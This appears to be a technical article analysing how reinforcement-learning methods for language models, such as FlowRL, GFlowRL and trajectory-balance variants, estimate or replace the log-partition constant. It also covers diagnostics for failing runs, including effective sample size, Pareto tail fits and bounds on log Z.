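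The same argument predicts little effect on the larger model, so the 3.7-point loss is harder to explain. It may come from differences between the runs. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for this test, and their FlowRL scores match those of Zhu and colleagues to the last digit, which suggests that they copied the scores instead of retraining the model. They state that the noise runs kept all of FlowRL's other settings, but their table of settings lists 16 responses per prompt, where Zhu and colleagues used eight, and a different sampling temperature for evaluation.

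Another result from Liu and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the noise test. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a constant log Z averaged 25.3%, barely above the untrained model's 23.0%, while *Flow of Reasoning*, with its single trained number, reached 29.5%. A constant of 0.5 should work at least as well as noise centered on 0.5. Liu and colleagues do not report the constant they used, so it may have been far from a sensible value.

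### Gradient explosions

Liu and colleagues also examined the gradient norms, or the overall size of each update's gradient, in a public log of a FlowRL run on mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter model. The norm exceeded 10⁶ in 55 of the 421 steps, first at step 106. The mean norm was 3.2 × 10¹⁴, compared with 0.24 for GRPO, but the largest step alone accounts for about 70% of that mean, so the median of about 1,100 better describes an ordinary step. Even FlowRL's smallest norm, 158, was far above the largest in the other two runs.

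The paper attributes the gradient explosions to poor estimates of log Z. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the noise test, which assumes that the network's outputs had a standard deviation of about 1. Errors of that size are small compared with a reward term of 15 and cannot raise the gradient norm a thousandfold. Either the network occasionally produced extreme values that the standard deviation does not reveal, or the explosions had another cause.

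One possible source is the network's own weights. If the program computes a single gradient norm for all trainable parameters, that norm includes the network's gradient as well as the policy's. Recording the two separately would show whether the network is the source. The norms from the runs with random noise would also help, because those runs have no network to train, but the paper does not report them.

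Gradient clipping can also keep a huge norm from producing a huge update. Liu and colleagues list a clipping threshold of 1.0, which scales any larger gradient down to a norm of 1. If the logged run used the same threshold, it clipped every step. The greater danger is then that the log-partition network's gradient makes up nearly all of the clipped gradient, leaving almost nothing for the policy. Clipping the two gradients separately would prevent this.

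FlowRL also failed to converge in the paper's experiments on generating attacks against language models, and with mixture-of-experts models of 30 and 235 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues again attribute these failures to the network, but they report no runs with random noise in these settings. They have a stake in the result because they propose a method without the network. But two of the six authors also co-wrote *FlowRL*, so the group is partly criticizing its own work.

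### A constant per token

The *PowerFlow* experiments show that a learned term can train stably, at least on conventional models of up to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues found that response length was a major source of instability in their setting. If the reference model gives each token an average log-probability of −0.3 and the target's power is 4, the residual is zero at the start of training only if z is −900 for a 1,000-token response and −450 for a 500-token response. A single z per prompt cannot fit both lengths, and its gradient varies by hundreds depending on which lengths the policy samples.

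*PowerFlow* therefore learns a constant per token and divides both log-probabilities by length. In the example, the required value is then −0.9 for both responses. The drawback is that this multiplies the target by a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially with length. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that gives the resulting average length. In a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 9% of the response pairs they compared had changed order relative to the original target.

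On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, *PowerFlow* averaged 42.2% over six benchmarks, close to the 42.4% of GRPO, which had access to correct answers. Each step took about 10% longer than with GRPO. At the same learning rate, *PowerFlow* needed about twice as many steps, though tripling the rate removed most of that difference. Chen and colleagues do not report results with noise in place of the network, so the experiments show that training can be stable with the learned term, but not that the term helps.

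### Learned constants in other losses

The loss also determines what a learned constant tracks. *f-Trajectory Balance* replaces the square in trajectory balance with other functions, so that the expected gradient on fresh samples matches that of a different f-divergence. For the family indexed by α, where 0 is the forward KL and 1 the reverse KL, the derivative of the loss with respect to the residual is

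(e^((α − 1)δ) − 1) / (α − 1).

A trained constant settles where this derivative averages zero. On fresh samples, with w = P/π_θ, that gives

z = (1/(1 − α)) · log E_πθ[w^(1−α)].

At α = 0, the right side is log E[w], which equals log Z for any policy, including one that has not yet reached the target. As α approaches 1, the right side tends to the average of log w, the quantity m that trajectory balance tracks.

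The effect of an error in the constant also depends on α. If z is too high by η, the expected gradient on fresh samples is multiplied by e^((α − 1)η), so the error leaves this gradient unchanged only at α = 1.

| Loss | Where z settles at the start of the running example | Gradient multiplier if z is 2 below log Z |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 1.37 | 7.4 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| α = 1 (trajectory balance) | 0.10 | 1 |

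Tracking the true log Z makes the learned value noisier. With z at 1.37 and a step size of 0.05, a single correct response raises z by 1.8 under the forward-KL loss but by 0.36 under trajectory balance. *f-Trajectory Balance* needs no step size for z because it fits the constant directly to each batch.

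## Replacing the learned term with an estimate from the rollout group

Training already produces a group of G responses for each prompt, and these can supply the constant without a network. When the policy equals the target, log P(y|x) − log π_θ(y|x) equals log Z(x) for every response. The average over the group can therefore stand in for log Z:

ẑ(x) = (1/G) Σ_i ℓ_i, with ℓ_i = log P(y_i|x) − log π_θ(y_i|x).

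Each ℓ_i is a log importance weight with the current policy as proposal. Because ẑ is a mean of logs, it is too low on average until the policy reaches the target. On fresh samples, its expected value is m, the value a learned log-partition term moves toward. The group mean is noisier than a learned term, but it does not lag behind the policy.

### The log-variance loss

With ẑ in place of log Z, the residual of each response is ẑ − ℓ_i, and the average squared residual is

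(1/G) Σ_i (ℓ_i − ẑ)²,

which is the variance of the log weights within the group. Adding the same number to every ℓ_i leaves a variance unchanged, so the loss doesn't depend on log Z at all.

*VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati et al., 2020) introduced this loss for variational inference, which fits a tractable distribution to one with an unknown normalizing constant. The log-variance loss is half the variance of log(π_θ/p) under any chosen sampling distribution. If the sampling distribution covers both π_θ and p, the loss is zero only when they match. When the samples are drawn from the current π_θ and treated as fixed data, the loss has the same gradient as the reverse KL.

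The loss therefore also has the right minimum on old responses. In the earlier example with only reference responses, freezing log Z one unit below its true value left the accuracy at 37%. The log-variance loss has its minimum at the 75% target because ẑ changes with the policy.

The variance equals (1/G²) Σ_{i<j} (ℓ_i − ℓ_j)², so this is the REBEL loss applied to every pair in the group. It shares REBEL's weakness that the loss does not change if all the sampled responses lose probability by the same factor.

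Two details of the gradient matter in code. First, it makes no difference whether the program differentiates through ẑ, because that part of the gradient is multiplied by the sum of the residuals, which is zero. Second, each response contributes to its own mean, which multiplies the expected gradient on fresh samples by 1 − 1/G, just as a batch-mean baseline does for weighted gradients. Richter and colleagues divide the sum of squares by G − 1 instead of G, which removes the shrinkage and gives exactly the leave-one-out baseline. (One sentence in their paper has the conversion factor upside down, but the formulas for the estimator are correct.)

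### One correct answer in eight

Suppose one of the eight responses in a group is correct at the start of the running example. The policy still equals the reference model, so ℓ is 5 for the correct response and 0 for the others, and ẑ = 5/8 = 0.625. The table compares this value with the true log Z and the log-sum-exp estimate from the same eight responses.

| Constant | Residual, correct | Residual, wrong | Mean squared residual |
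|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, 0.625 | −4.375 | 0.625 | 2.73 |
| True log Z, 1.37 | −3.63 | 1.37 | 3.29 |
| Log-sum-exp, 2.97 | −2.03 | 2.97 | 8.22 |

Each residual in the first row is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, multiplied by −β. The mean reward is 0.125, so the correct response is 0.875 above the mean and the wrong ones are 0.125 below it. With β = 5, the residuals are −4.375 and 0.625. Gradient descent reverses the sign again, so the first step is an ordinary policy gradient with the group's mean reward as baseline, multiplied by 2β. GRPO uses the same differences but divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

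The group mean is less than half of the true log Z, yet it gives the smallest residuals. A baseline should be close to the average of the quantity it offsets, and the log weights average 0.10 at the start. Log-sum-exp estimates log Z itself, so a single correct response with a weight of 148.4 moves it far from most of the log weights. The group mean also makes the residuals sum to zero, so any component shared by all the scores in the group cancels exactly, whereas with the other two constants it adds noise.

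As the policy approaches the target, the best baseline and ẑ both approach log Z. If training multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by one factor and those of all wrong responses by another, the log weights change as follows.

| Accuracy of the policy | ℓ, correct | ℓ, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 2.29 | 0.34 |
| 75% (the target) | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 90% | 1.19 | 2.28 |

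When the model matches the target distribution, any group of responses gives log Z exactly. Above 75%, the order reverses and the updates lower the probability of correct responses, whereas plain reward maximization has no such threshold.

Richter and colleagues argue more generally that the group mean is close to the best constant baseline. For each parameter, the best constant differs from the average log weight by a correction that depends on the covariance between the log weight and the squared score. They prove that the correction is small relative to the baseline when KL(π_θ‖p) is either very large or close to zero. This is a weak guarantee because adding 100 to every reward makes the baseline far larger without changing the correction or the training problem.

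In the one-parameter policy, the correction is large. The best constant at the start is 4.9, because the correct response has a much larger score than a wrong one. If correct and wrong responses had scores of equal size, the correction would be zero and the average log weight would be the best constant.

### Groups with equal rewards

If all eight responses are wrong at the start, every ℓ_i and every residual is zero, so the policy doesn't change. The same happens if all eight are correct.

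Later in training, a group with equal rewards can still produce an update. The reward cancels, and the residuals depend only on how far each response's probability has moved from the reference model. Suppose the policy writes the common solution 58% of the time and the rare one 2%, while the target ratio is three to one. In a group with seven copies of the common solution and one of the rare one, the residuals are 0.28 for the common solution and −1.99 for the rare one, so the update makes the rare solution more likely. GRPO without a KL penalty would produce no update from this group, because all eight rewards are 1.

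Equal-reward groups therefore help preserve variety, which reward differences alone cannot do, but they contain no information about the balance between correct and wrong responses. In the running example, every response is wrong in 85% of the first groups of eight, and using the group mean does not make a correct response appear sooner.

### Asynchronous trajectory balance

Since the log-variance loss doesn't require fresh samples, a system can generate responses and train at the same time. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss this way in a method called TBA. On a 16-GPU system, 15 GPUs generate responses with slightly outdated copies of the policy, then score and save them, while the other GPU trains on the saved responses. The GPUs periodically pause to exchange new responses and updated parameters.

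This division suits language models because they generate one token at a time, whereas the trainer can compute the probability of a finished response in a single pass. For each stored group, the trainer recomputes log π_θ with the current parameters, computes ẑ and minimizes the log-variance loss, without needing a staleness ratio.

For each prompt, the trainer also chooses at random whether to favor recent stored responses or select them by reward. Reward-based selection either favors high rewards or aims for an even mix of high and low ones. An even mix helps most when correct responses are rare. Suppose storage holds 200 reference responses for the running example, about four of them correct. A group with these four and four wrong ones has ẑ = 2.5 and residuals of −2.5 and 2.5. This group pushes the one-parameter policy toward correct answers about 15 times as strongly as a fresh group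 does on average.

In that group, ẑ reflects how the responses were selected and carries little information about log Z. The minimum of the loss stays the same because the loss depends only on differences between log weights. Selecting only correct responses would be a mistake because the reward would cancel out of those differences. Bartoldson and colleagues also warn that training only on high-reward responses can reduce variety. Reusing four correct texts many times adds a risk of memorization.

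TBA trained at least four times as fast as the methods it was compared with on mathematics, summarization and a third task with a learned reward, with similar or better performance. The baseline scores for mathematics come from earlier papers that used comparable hardware. The speedup is therefore a result of the whole system, and we can't tell from it how much the loss itself contributes.

*f-Trajectory Balance* provides a harder test of training on old responses. It trained language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics with responses 50 updates out of date, using batch-fitted constants and no staleness ratio, clipping or masking. Standard GRPO could not be used with this delay, and an improved version of PPO gave inconsistent results across models. Each configuration ran with three random seeds. The fitted constant is the group mean for the squared loss and another kind of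 center for other losses in the family, such as the group median for an absolute-value loss.

### The mean reward in Kimi k1.5

A cheaper estimate omits the probabilities altogether. According to *f-Trajectory Balance*, Moonshot AI's language models Kimi k1.5 (2025) and Kimi K2 use the policy that generated the responses, π_old, as the reference model in the loss. Each log weight is then

ℓ_i = β r_i − log[π_θ(y_i|x) / π_old(y_i|x)].

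The second term is zero before the first update on a batch, so ẑ equals β times the group's mean reward. Kimi training keeps using the mean reward after that, so the trainer doesn't have to compute probabilities for the whole group before forming the constant.

The approximation gets worse as the policy moves away from π_old. Suppose the stored responses are 1,000 tokens long and have become less likely by an average of 0.001 nats per token. Their log ratios then average −1, so β times the mean reward is 1 below the full group mean. This makes every residual 1 too low, so the update tends to raise the probability of every stored response. That pulls the policy back toward π_old, which may help stability but slows learning. The omitted log-ratio term matters less at large β, because the reward term dominates.

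Changing the reference model also raises the inverse temperature in stages, as in OAPL, so the repeated procedure has no fixed target. The constant is still easy to estimate in each round.

### How GFlowRL uses the group

GFlowRL, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds a group estimate to a loss similar to FlowRL's. They trace the idea to Zhang, Rainone and colleagues, who used a log-variance loss for scheduling computations in *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023). GFlowRL works as follows:

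1. Average β r + log π_ref − log π_old over the group to get ẑ.
2. For each response, compute the flow gap, g_i = ẑ + (1/|y_i|) log[π_old(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x)] − β r_i, which is the residual before the first update.
3. Clip g_i to the range from −ε_low to ε_high.
4. Add (1/|y_i|) log[π_θ(y_i|x) / π_old(y_i|x)] to the clipped gap, square the sum, weight it by a capped staleness ratio and average over the group.

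The program treats ẑ as a constant (stop-gradient). This makes no difference in the log-variance loss, but here ẑ is computed from the old policy and stays fixed during all updates on a batch, so it can become outdated. In the running example, if ẑ stayed at its average starting value of 0.10 and the policy trained only on reference responses, with no staleness ratio, clipping or division by length, accuracy would settle at about 24% instead of 75%. GFlowRL limits this problem by replacing the batch after a few updates and by using the staleness ratio.

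Clipping keeps a response with an extreme residual from dominating the update. Liu and colleagues set ε_low below ε_high and explain that this leaves more room to raise the probability of undersampled correct answers. But in their formula, a negative residual raises a response's probability, so the tighter limit, ε_low, leaves less room for increases than for decreases.

The listed settings include clip limits of 0.2 and 0.28, under the same symbols, but do not specify whether they apply to the flow gap or the staleness ratio. If they apply to the flow gap, they are very tight. At GFlowRL's default β of 8, a group with one correct response in eight has initial gaps of −7 and 1, which are clipped to −0.2 and 0.28. These clipped values are the same for any β of 5 or more, so on average the first update is an ordinary policy gradient with a reward difference of 0.48. At β = 1, only the correct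 response's gap reaches its limit, and the difference is 0.325. The difference changes far less than β does, which would help explain why accuracy after 100 steps ranged only from 36.4% to 38.2% as β varied from 1 to 15.

### A mismatch over length

GFlowRL's estimate, ẑ, uses the log ratio of the whole response, while its residual divides that ratio by the number of tokens. This mismatch has no effect at the start, when both the whole-response and per-token log ratios are zero. But if the policy has drifted by 0.05 nats per token over 1,000-token responses, the drift lowers ẑ by 50, although the residual needs an adjustment of only 0.05.

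At β = 8, a difference in reward can change the gap by at most 8. If ẑ is too low by 50, every gap is far below zero, so clipping gives correct and wrong responses the same value and the reward has no effect on the update. GFlowRL could hardly have produced its reported gains this way, so either the drift was very small or the code differs from the published formula.

The mismatch also rules out the zero-loss solution that is supposed to justify the method. Suppose all responses have length L and every residual is zero. Then log(π_θ/π_ref) = L(β r − ẑ), and averaging over the policy's responses gives

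KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = L(β R − ẑ),

where R is the policy's average reward. But the estimate in step 1 averages β R − KL(π_θ‖π_ref). Substituting it for ẑ gives KL = L · KL, which for L > 1 is possible only if the policy still equals the reference model. The proof in the paper avoids this problem because it assumes no division by length. A later remark discusses the division but does not check whether the estimate still agrees with the residual.

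Dividing the estimate by length as well would restore a zero-loss solution for responses of equal length. As in FlowRL, the target would still have an inverse temperature of Lβ instead of β, and mixed lengths would distort it. Liu and colleagues accept these changes to keep training stable. They also filter groups by accuracy, which usually means discarding groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. If so, GFlowRL loses the equal-reward updates that help preserve variety.

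### Results from 7 to 235 billion parameters

The mathematics scores below are average accuracies over six benchmarks, in percent. The programming scores are Codeforces ratings.

| Starting model and task | Untrained | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 23.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 22.7 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 7B, programming | 887 | 1,314 | 1,549 | 1,646 |
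| DeepSeek-distilled 14B, programming | not given | 1,936 | 1,904 | 2,048 |
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 74.5 | 75.8 | did not converge | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, mathematics | 81.3 | 82.4 | did not converge | 83.4 |

The GRPO entry for the 14-billion-parameter model is DeepCoder, an openly released model trained with an improved version of GRPO. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the paper's text reports 49.4% for GFlowRL, but the six scores in the paper's table average 50.4%.

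GFlowRL scores highest in every row, though its advantage over FlowRL on mathematics falls from 5.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 2.0 at 32 billion. The GRPO and FlowRL averages for both Qwen2.5 models match those that Zhu and colleagues published, so these rows probably compare runs from different research groups with different settings.

In the 14-billion-parameter comparison, GFlowRL solved 257 of 408 Codeforces problems within 16 attempts and DeepCoder solved 151. DeepCoder solved only two problems that GFlowRL did not. In several of the paper's examples, DeepCoder's output is unfinished reasoning with no working program, so part of GFlowRL's lead may come from finishing answers more reliably. GFlowRL trained for 400 steps and DeepCoder for 600, so a longer run does not explain the lead.

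Both Qwen3 models use a mixture of experts. The 30-billion-parameter model activates about 3 billion parameters per token, and the larger one activates about 22 billion. On the larger model, GFlowRL trained for only 30 steps because compute was limited, while GRPO trained for 100. GFlowRL's one-point lead comes from a single comparison, but the run shows that the method can remain stable for 30 steps at this size.

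GFlowRL also trained successfully on the red-teaming task, where rewards are noisy. FlowRL failed to converge on that task and on both Qwen3 models. But GFlowRL clips the residuals as well as removing the log-partition network, and the paper does not test FlowRL with that clipping. FlowRL's failures are therefore stronger evidence for the full GFlowRL method than for the group estimate alone.

When the paper tested GFlowRL without clipping, average accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 40.92% to 37.02%, and the mean gradient norm rose from 0.095 to 0.601. The accuracy comparison may be unfair because the two runs may have differed in length. According to the paper, all the ablations ran for 100 steps, but 40.92% is also the score in the main results, where training could last 300 steps. In the separate test of β, GFlowRL with its default settings scored 38.2% after 100 steps.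 If the run without clipping also stopped at 100 steps, clipping added about 1.2 points instead of 3.9.

Liu and colleagues write that the log-variance loss barely improved on the untrained model, citing an appendix. The only matching result there is the 25.3% run labeled as using a constant log Z. If that run used the log-variance loss, then a method with nearly the same constant as GFlowRL trailed it by more than 15 points, and clipping, division by length or other settings would have to explain the difference, rather than the group estimate.

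### Two results that seem to conflict

GFlowRL reports that random values of log Z did not harm FlowRL on a 7-billion-parameter model. But Wang and colleagues saw DISA's average fall from 65.5% to 37.1% when they estimated log Z with a weaker proposal. Both experiments changed only log Z, which is the same for every response to a prompt. On fresh samples with ordinary trajectory balance, neither change should affect the expected gradient.

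Wang and colleagues explain their result with a bound. If the root-mean-square error in log Z is σ, the loss changes by at most σ² + 2σ√L, where L is the loss with the exact constant. But the loss can increase without changing the average gradient, so the bound does not explain a 28-point drop, which has four other possible explanations.

On responses from an older policy, an error η in log Z no longer cancels. A positive η pushes the policy away from the one that generated the responses, and a negative η pulls it back. The FlowRL test redrew its random values at every step, so most of their effect averaged out, but DISA's network makes the same error each time a prompt returns. If the weaker proposal missed correct responses and its estimates were too low, learning would slow down, which fits a final score between 65.5% and the untrained model's 29.7%.

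**The size of the error.** The random values had a standard deviation of 1, and the reward term was typically around 15, so the random values barely changed the residuals. DISA's errors could have been much larger, because its log weights compare whole responses from two different models. An error of 50 would raise the mean squared residual from about 225 to about 2,700, and training might then need 12 times as many responses for the same precision. The size of DISA's errors is unknown because Wang and colleagues did not compare its estimates with a reliable value of log Z.

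**Division by length.** If the residual contains (1/|y|) log π_θ, an error in the constant affects training even on fresh samples. It adds

2η · E_πθ[(1/|y|) · ∇log π_θ] = 2η · ∇E_πθ[1/|y|]

to the gradient. A constant that is too low therefore favors shorter responses, and one that is too high favors longer ones. On mathematics problems, steady pressure toward short answers could cut reasoning off early. This could explain why the weaker proposal left DISA below the untrained model on two benchmarks, which slower learning alone does not explain well. Wang and colleagues state their theory for undivided log ratios and note that some implementations divide by length, but they do not specify which version DISA used.

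In the FlowRL test, training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 23.0% to about 36%, so even a complete failure to learn would have lowered its final accuracy by only about 13 points. DISA's model gained almost 36 points with the stronger proposal. Its accuracy also depended more on the algorithm, reaching 49.4% with GRPO and 62.7% with GSPO. Neither paper repeated its test with several random seeds.

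It is unclear from the evidence which explanation is right. Division by length explains the most, because it can turn a consistent error into a consistent change in behavior even without any old responses. It would also barely affect the FlowRL test, since the random values there were on average only about half a unit from a sensible constant.

A controlled experiment could separate the four. It would train both base models with the same program, use a group mean on the same length scale as the residual, and add a known error to that mean. The error would be redrawn at every step or fixed for each prompt, small or large relative to the reward term, and positive or negative. Each version would run with one update per batch and with eight, both with and without division by length.

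| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Old responses | Fixed errors do harm with eight updates per batch but not with one |
| Size of the error | Large errors do harm even when redrawn at every step, with one update per batch |
| Division by length | Fixed errors make responses shorter or longer depending on their sign, and the effect disappears without the division |
| Differences in training | The same error costs far more accuracy on DISA's base model |

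A smaller test could start from DISA's existing runs and replace only the weaker proposal's frozen predictions with group means. This would show whether the constant caused the drop in accuracy. If accuracy returned to about 65%, the response lengths in the original training log would help distinguish pressure on length from the other causes.

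## Recognizing and diagnosing a failing run

The DISA results would be easier to interpret if Wang and colleagues had reported the weights behind each estimate of log Z. Storing them takes little space. For each response, the program records the prompt, the training step, the response length and the two parts of the log weight ℓ (the reward term, β r, and the model term, log π_ref − log q).

Before training begins, if the policy still equals the reference model and generates its own responses, the model term should be zero for every response. If it isn't, either the generating and training programs compute different probabilities for the same response, or a setting such as temperature has changed the proposal.

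### What a healthy run looks like

The table shows how the running example changes as the policy improves. As before, the relative probabilities among correct responses stay the same, as do those among wrong responses. The third and fourth columns are averages over many groups of eight fresh responses.

| Accuracy of the policy | True ESS fraction | Measured ESS, out of 8 | Measured log Ẑ | Variance of ℓ |
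|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5% | 7.0 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 17% | 4.5 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 51% | 4.5 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 80% | 6.5 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| 75% (the target) | 100% | 8.0 | 1.37 | 0 |

The measured ESS falls at first, to about 3.9 at 20% accuracy, even though the true ESS fraction rises throughout. It falls because more groups contain a correct response, whose large weight makes the weights uneven. An early fall is therefore a good sign, but an ESS that stays near 1 on a prompt the policy often solves suggests a problem.

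The largest weight's share of the total adds little information beyond the ESS, but it shows which response to read. When one response in eight is correct at the start, that response has 95.5% of the weight and the ESS is 1.1, which is normal for a hard prompt. If the large weight comes from the reward term, the policy has found a rare good answer. If it comes from the model term, the response may just be short or old, or contain a token to which the two programs assign different probabilities.

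The variance of the log weights also rises at first, peaking at about 1.03 near 15% accuracy, and then falls to zero. When the group mean replaces log Z, this variance is the training loss, so the loss can double while training is going well. It is more worrying if the variance keeps growing along with response length, because this suggests that the model term now outweighs the reward.

Within a prompt, the residual has the same variance as the log weights. Its mean depends on where the constant comes from:

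- With the exact log Z and fresh samples, the mean residual is KL(π_θ‖p), which falls from 1.27 to zero in the example.
- With a learned constant, a mean far from zero shows that the constant is lagging behind the policy.
- With the group mean, the average residual is always zero and carries no information.

If the variance is close to zero but the mean stays at −1, the constant is probably too low by 1.

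The true log Z of a prompt changes only if β, the reward or the reference model changes. Estimates from small groups still rise during a healthy run, from 0.45 to 1.37 in the table, because early groups usually miss the correct responses. A sustained fall in the estimates late in training suggests that the policy has stopped producing some responses that the target favors. To rule out a software fault, you can save one batch of responses with their original proposal probabilities and recompute log Ẑ from it later. Any change beyond rounding error means that β, the reward or the reference model has changed.

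The gradient norm should be recorded before clipping, and separately for the policy and any log-partition network. Some spikes are only sampling noise. At the start of the running example, the one-parameter policy's forward-KL gradient, without a baseline or the factor 1/Z, is 18.2 for a group with one correct response and −0.02 for a group with none, a 900-fold difference in size. A spike without an unusually large weight or residual needs another explanation. For example, FlowRL's extreme gradient norms may have come from its log-partition network.

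### A perfect effective sample size

When none of the eight responses is correct, every weight is 1 and the ESS is 8, its maximum, but log Ẑ is 0 instead of 1.37. This happens in 85% of the first groups. The ESS doesn't reveal the error because it measures only how evenly the weights are spread over the sampled responses.

The ESS can also be high late in training even though the sampler misses most of the target. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, studied samplers for continuous distributions and proved that the ESS is at its maximum when a sampler reproduces part of the target perfectly and ignores the rest. In one test, the target had eight separate components and the sampler matched one. The ESS fraction was between 0.98 and 1.00, although the sampler missed 87% of the target. Trained samplers that covered two of the eight components also had ESS fractions above 0.9.

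Xu distinguishes this failure from one in which the sampler reaches every region but in the wrong proportions. The average weight detects the first and the ESS detects the second, as three policies from the running example show.

| Policy | ESS fraction | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the target | 100% | 3.95 |
| Reaches everything, but with 30% accuracy | 51% | 3.95 |
| Matches the target except that it never writes the rare solution | 100% | 3.21 |

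The average weight in the last row is 19% too low, which is exactly the rare solution's share of the target. We can notice this only if we know that the correct value is 3.95.

### Looking for what the samples missed

The simplest check is to draw more responses. Monitoring 50 prompts with 200 reference responses each takes 10,000 responses, about as many as ten training steps with 128 prompts and groups of eight. At a 2% pass rate, 200 responses have a 98% chance of including a correct one. Grosse showed that large overestimates are rare, so if a small group and a large batch give very different values of log Ẑ, the higher value is usually more credible.

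Every proposal estimates the same Z, so comparing the policy's estimate with one from a different proposal can reveal responses the policy no longer generates. The comparison fails if the second estimate is also too low. Suppose the policy has lost the rare solution and its own responses give an estimate of 3.21. Eight reference responses usually give 1, which wrongly suggests that the policy misses nothing. Xu observed this error when the reference estimates used too little computation. Even with 2,700 reference responses, the gap between 3.21 and 3.95 is only about twice the standard error.

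Scoring known good responses takes much less compute, because each needs only one pass through the policy and the reference model. These responses can come from a dataset, a stronger model or an earlier stage of training. Suppose the policy gives the rare solution a probability of 0.01% and otherwise matches the target. The policy's other responses all have a log weight of about 1.17, while the rare solution has one of 8.9, so scoring a single example of it is enough to reveal the problem. With long responses, the model term adds noise, so the fair comparison is with sampled responses of similar length.

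If the added responses are exact samples from the target, they also give a better estimate of the ESS. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) calls this the forward estimate and uses it to detect regions that a model has dropped. For the policy just described, the forward estimate of the ESS fraction is 0.3%, while the estimate from the policy's own samples is nearly 100%. Ten target samples have an 88% chance of including the rare solution. Known good responses chosen another way can reveal a dropped region, but they do not give a valid ESS estimate.

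Another test is whether a larger batch still yields new kinds of answer. Xu compares the number of regions found by a full search with the number found by a quarter of it. For text, this would mean counting distinct solution methods, which are harder to define. The test can also pass when regions are missing. In one of Xu's runs, both searches found the same four of eight regions, and the estimate of the missing share was off by 0.29. Xu proves that no finite number of evaluations can guarantee that nothing is missing, so passing any of these tests gives only limited reassurance.

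### Fitting the tail of the weights

The largest weights in a batch give some indication that larger ones are still to come. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the M largest of S weights, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S. The fitted shape parameter, k, describes how slowly the upper tail falls off. The weights have finite variance if k is below 1/2. If k is between 1/2 and 1, the variance is infinite but the mean exists, and if k is 1 or above, the mean is infinite too.

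For a reliable estimate, Stan's *loo glossary*, part of the documentation for a widely used statistics package, requires k to be below both 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), where S is the sample size. The limit is 0.5 for 100 samples, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 from about 2,200 upward. For a group of eight, the limit is negative and S/5 leaves only one or two weights to fit, so the test is better suited to the larger monitoring batches.

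The average distance of the top M log weights above the cutoff is a simple substitute for the full fit. For normally distributed rewards and 1,000 reference responses, it gives a k of about 0.5 when βσ = 1, 0.9 when βσ = 2 and 1.4 when βσ = 3. Only the first is below the limit. In theory, the weights have finite variance in all three cases, so k describes the tail at the scale of the sample. In an experiment by Vehtari and colleagues, three pairs of distributions all had an estimated k of about 0.65 with 100 draws, but larger samples gave 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28, so a high k is worth rechecking with more samples.

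The test suits graded rewards and weights with a varying model term, but not the running example, where about 20 of the 1,000 reference responses are correct. The procedure would take the 95 largest weights, but 20 of these are 148.4 and 75 are exactly 1, so they don't form a smooth tail to fit. The test also cannot detect a separate region that the proposal never reaches, because it only extrapolates from the sampled weights.

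Vehtari and colleagues also replace the largest weights with values from the fitted curve, which makes estimates more stable. But *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) warns that no such adjustment can correct a proposal that is too far from the target.

### Bounding log Z from both sides

Since log Ẑ is too low on average, a second estimate that is too high on average would show how large the error could be. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) obtain such an estimate by adding an exact sample from the target.

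In the simplest version, we draw one response from the target and K − 1 from the proposal, then compute log Ẑ from all K. This multiplies the probability of each possible batch by Ẑ/Z. Batches that overestimate Z therefore turn up more often, which makes the average of log Ẑ at least log Z. In the running example, exactly one response is correct in 14% of ordinary groups of eight, compared with 68% of groups that include a target sample.

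| Responses K | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 3.76 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 1.21 | 1.51 |

The true value is 1.37. With eight responses, the gap of nearly 2 shows that the estimate is poor, even though most ordinary groups have a perfect ESS. The bounds hold only on average, and a single batch can fall on the wrong side of the true value, so each bound needs several repetitions.

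Sequential Monte Carlo narrows the gap by working on partial responses. It extends K texts one token at a time, weights each by how promising it looks, then copies texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. Multiplying the average weight from each step gives an unbiased estimate of Z. For the upper bound, one of the K texts follows the exact target sample, and the procedure always keeps at least one copy of it.

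Zhao and colleagues train a "twist function" to estimate how well a partial text is likely to turn out. They tested the bounds on a small story-writing model, with a target restricted to rare toxic stories. When they used the original model as the proposal without resampling, the lower-bound batches generally contained no qualifying stories. Resampling with the twist function eventually brought the two bounds together. Also using the twist function to choose tokens achieved this with far fewer samples.

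The upper bound requires an exact target sample, which is available in two main situations:

- **Rejection sampling** works when the weights have a known maximum. In the running example it takes 38 reference responses on average, but the toxic-story test could require hundreds of thousands.
- **Simulated data** works when the target is a distribution over possible causes of some observation. For example, a model can write a passage and its continuation, after which the passage is an exact sample of the text that could precede that continuation.

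Simulation does not usually provide an exact target sample for a given prompt and reward function. A correct solution from a dataset is not an exact target sample either, so using one could make the upper bound too low.

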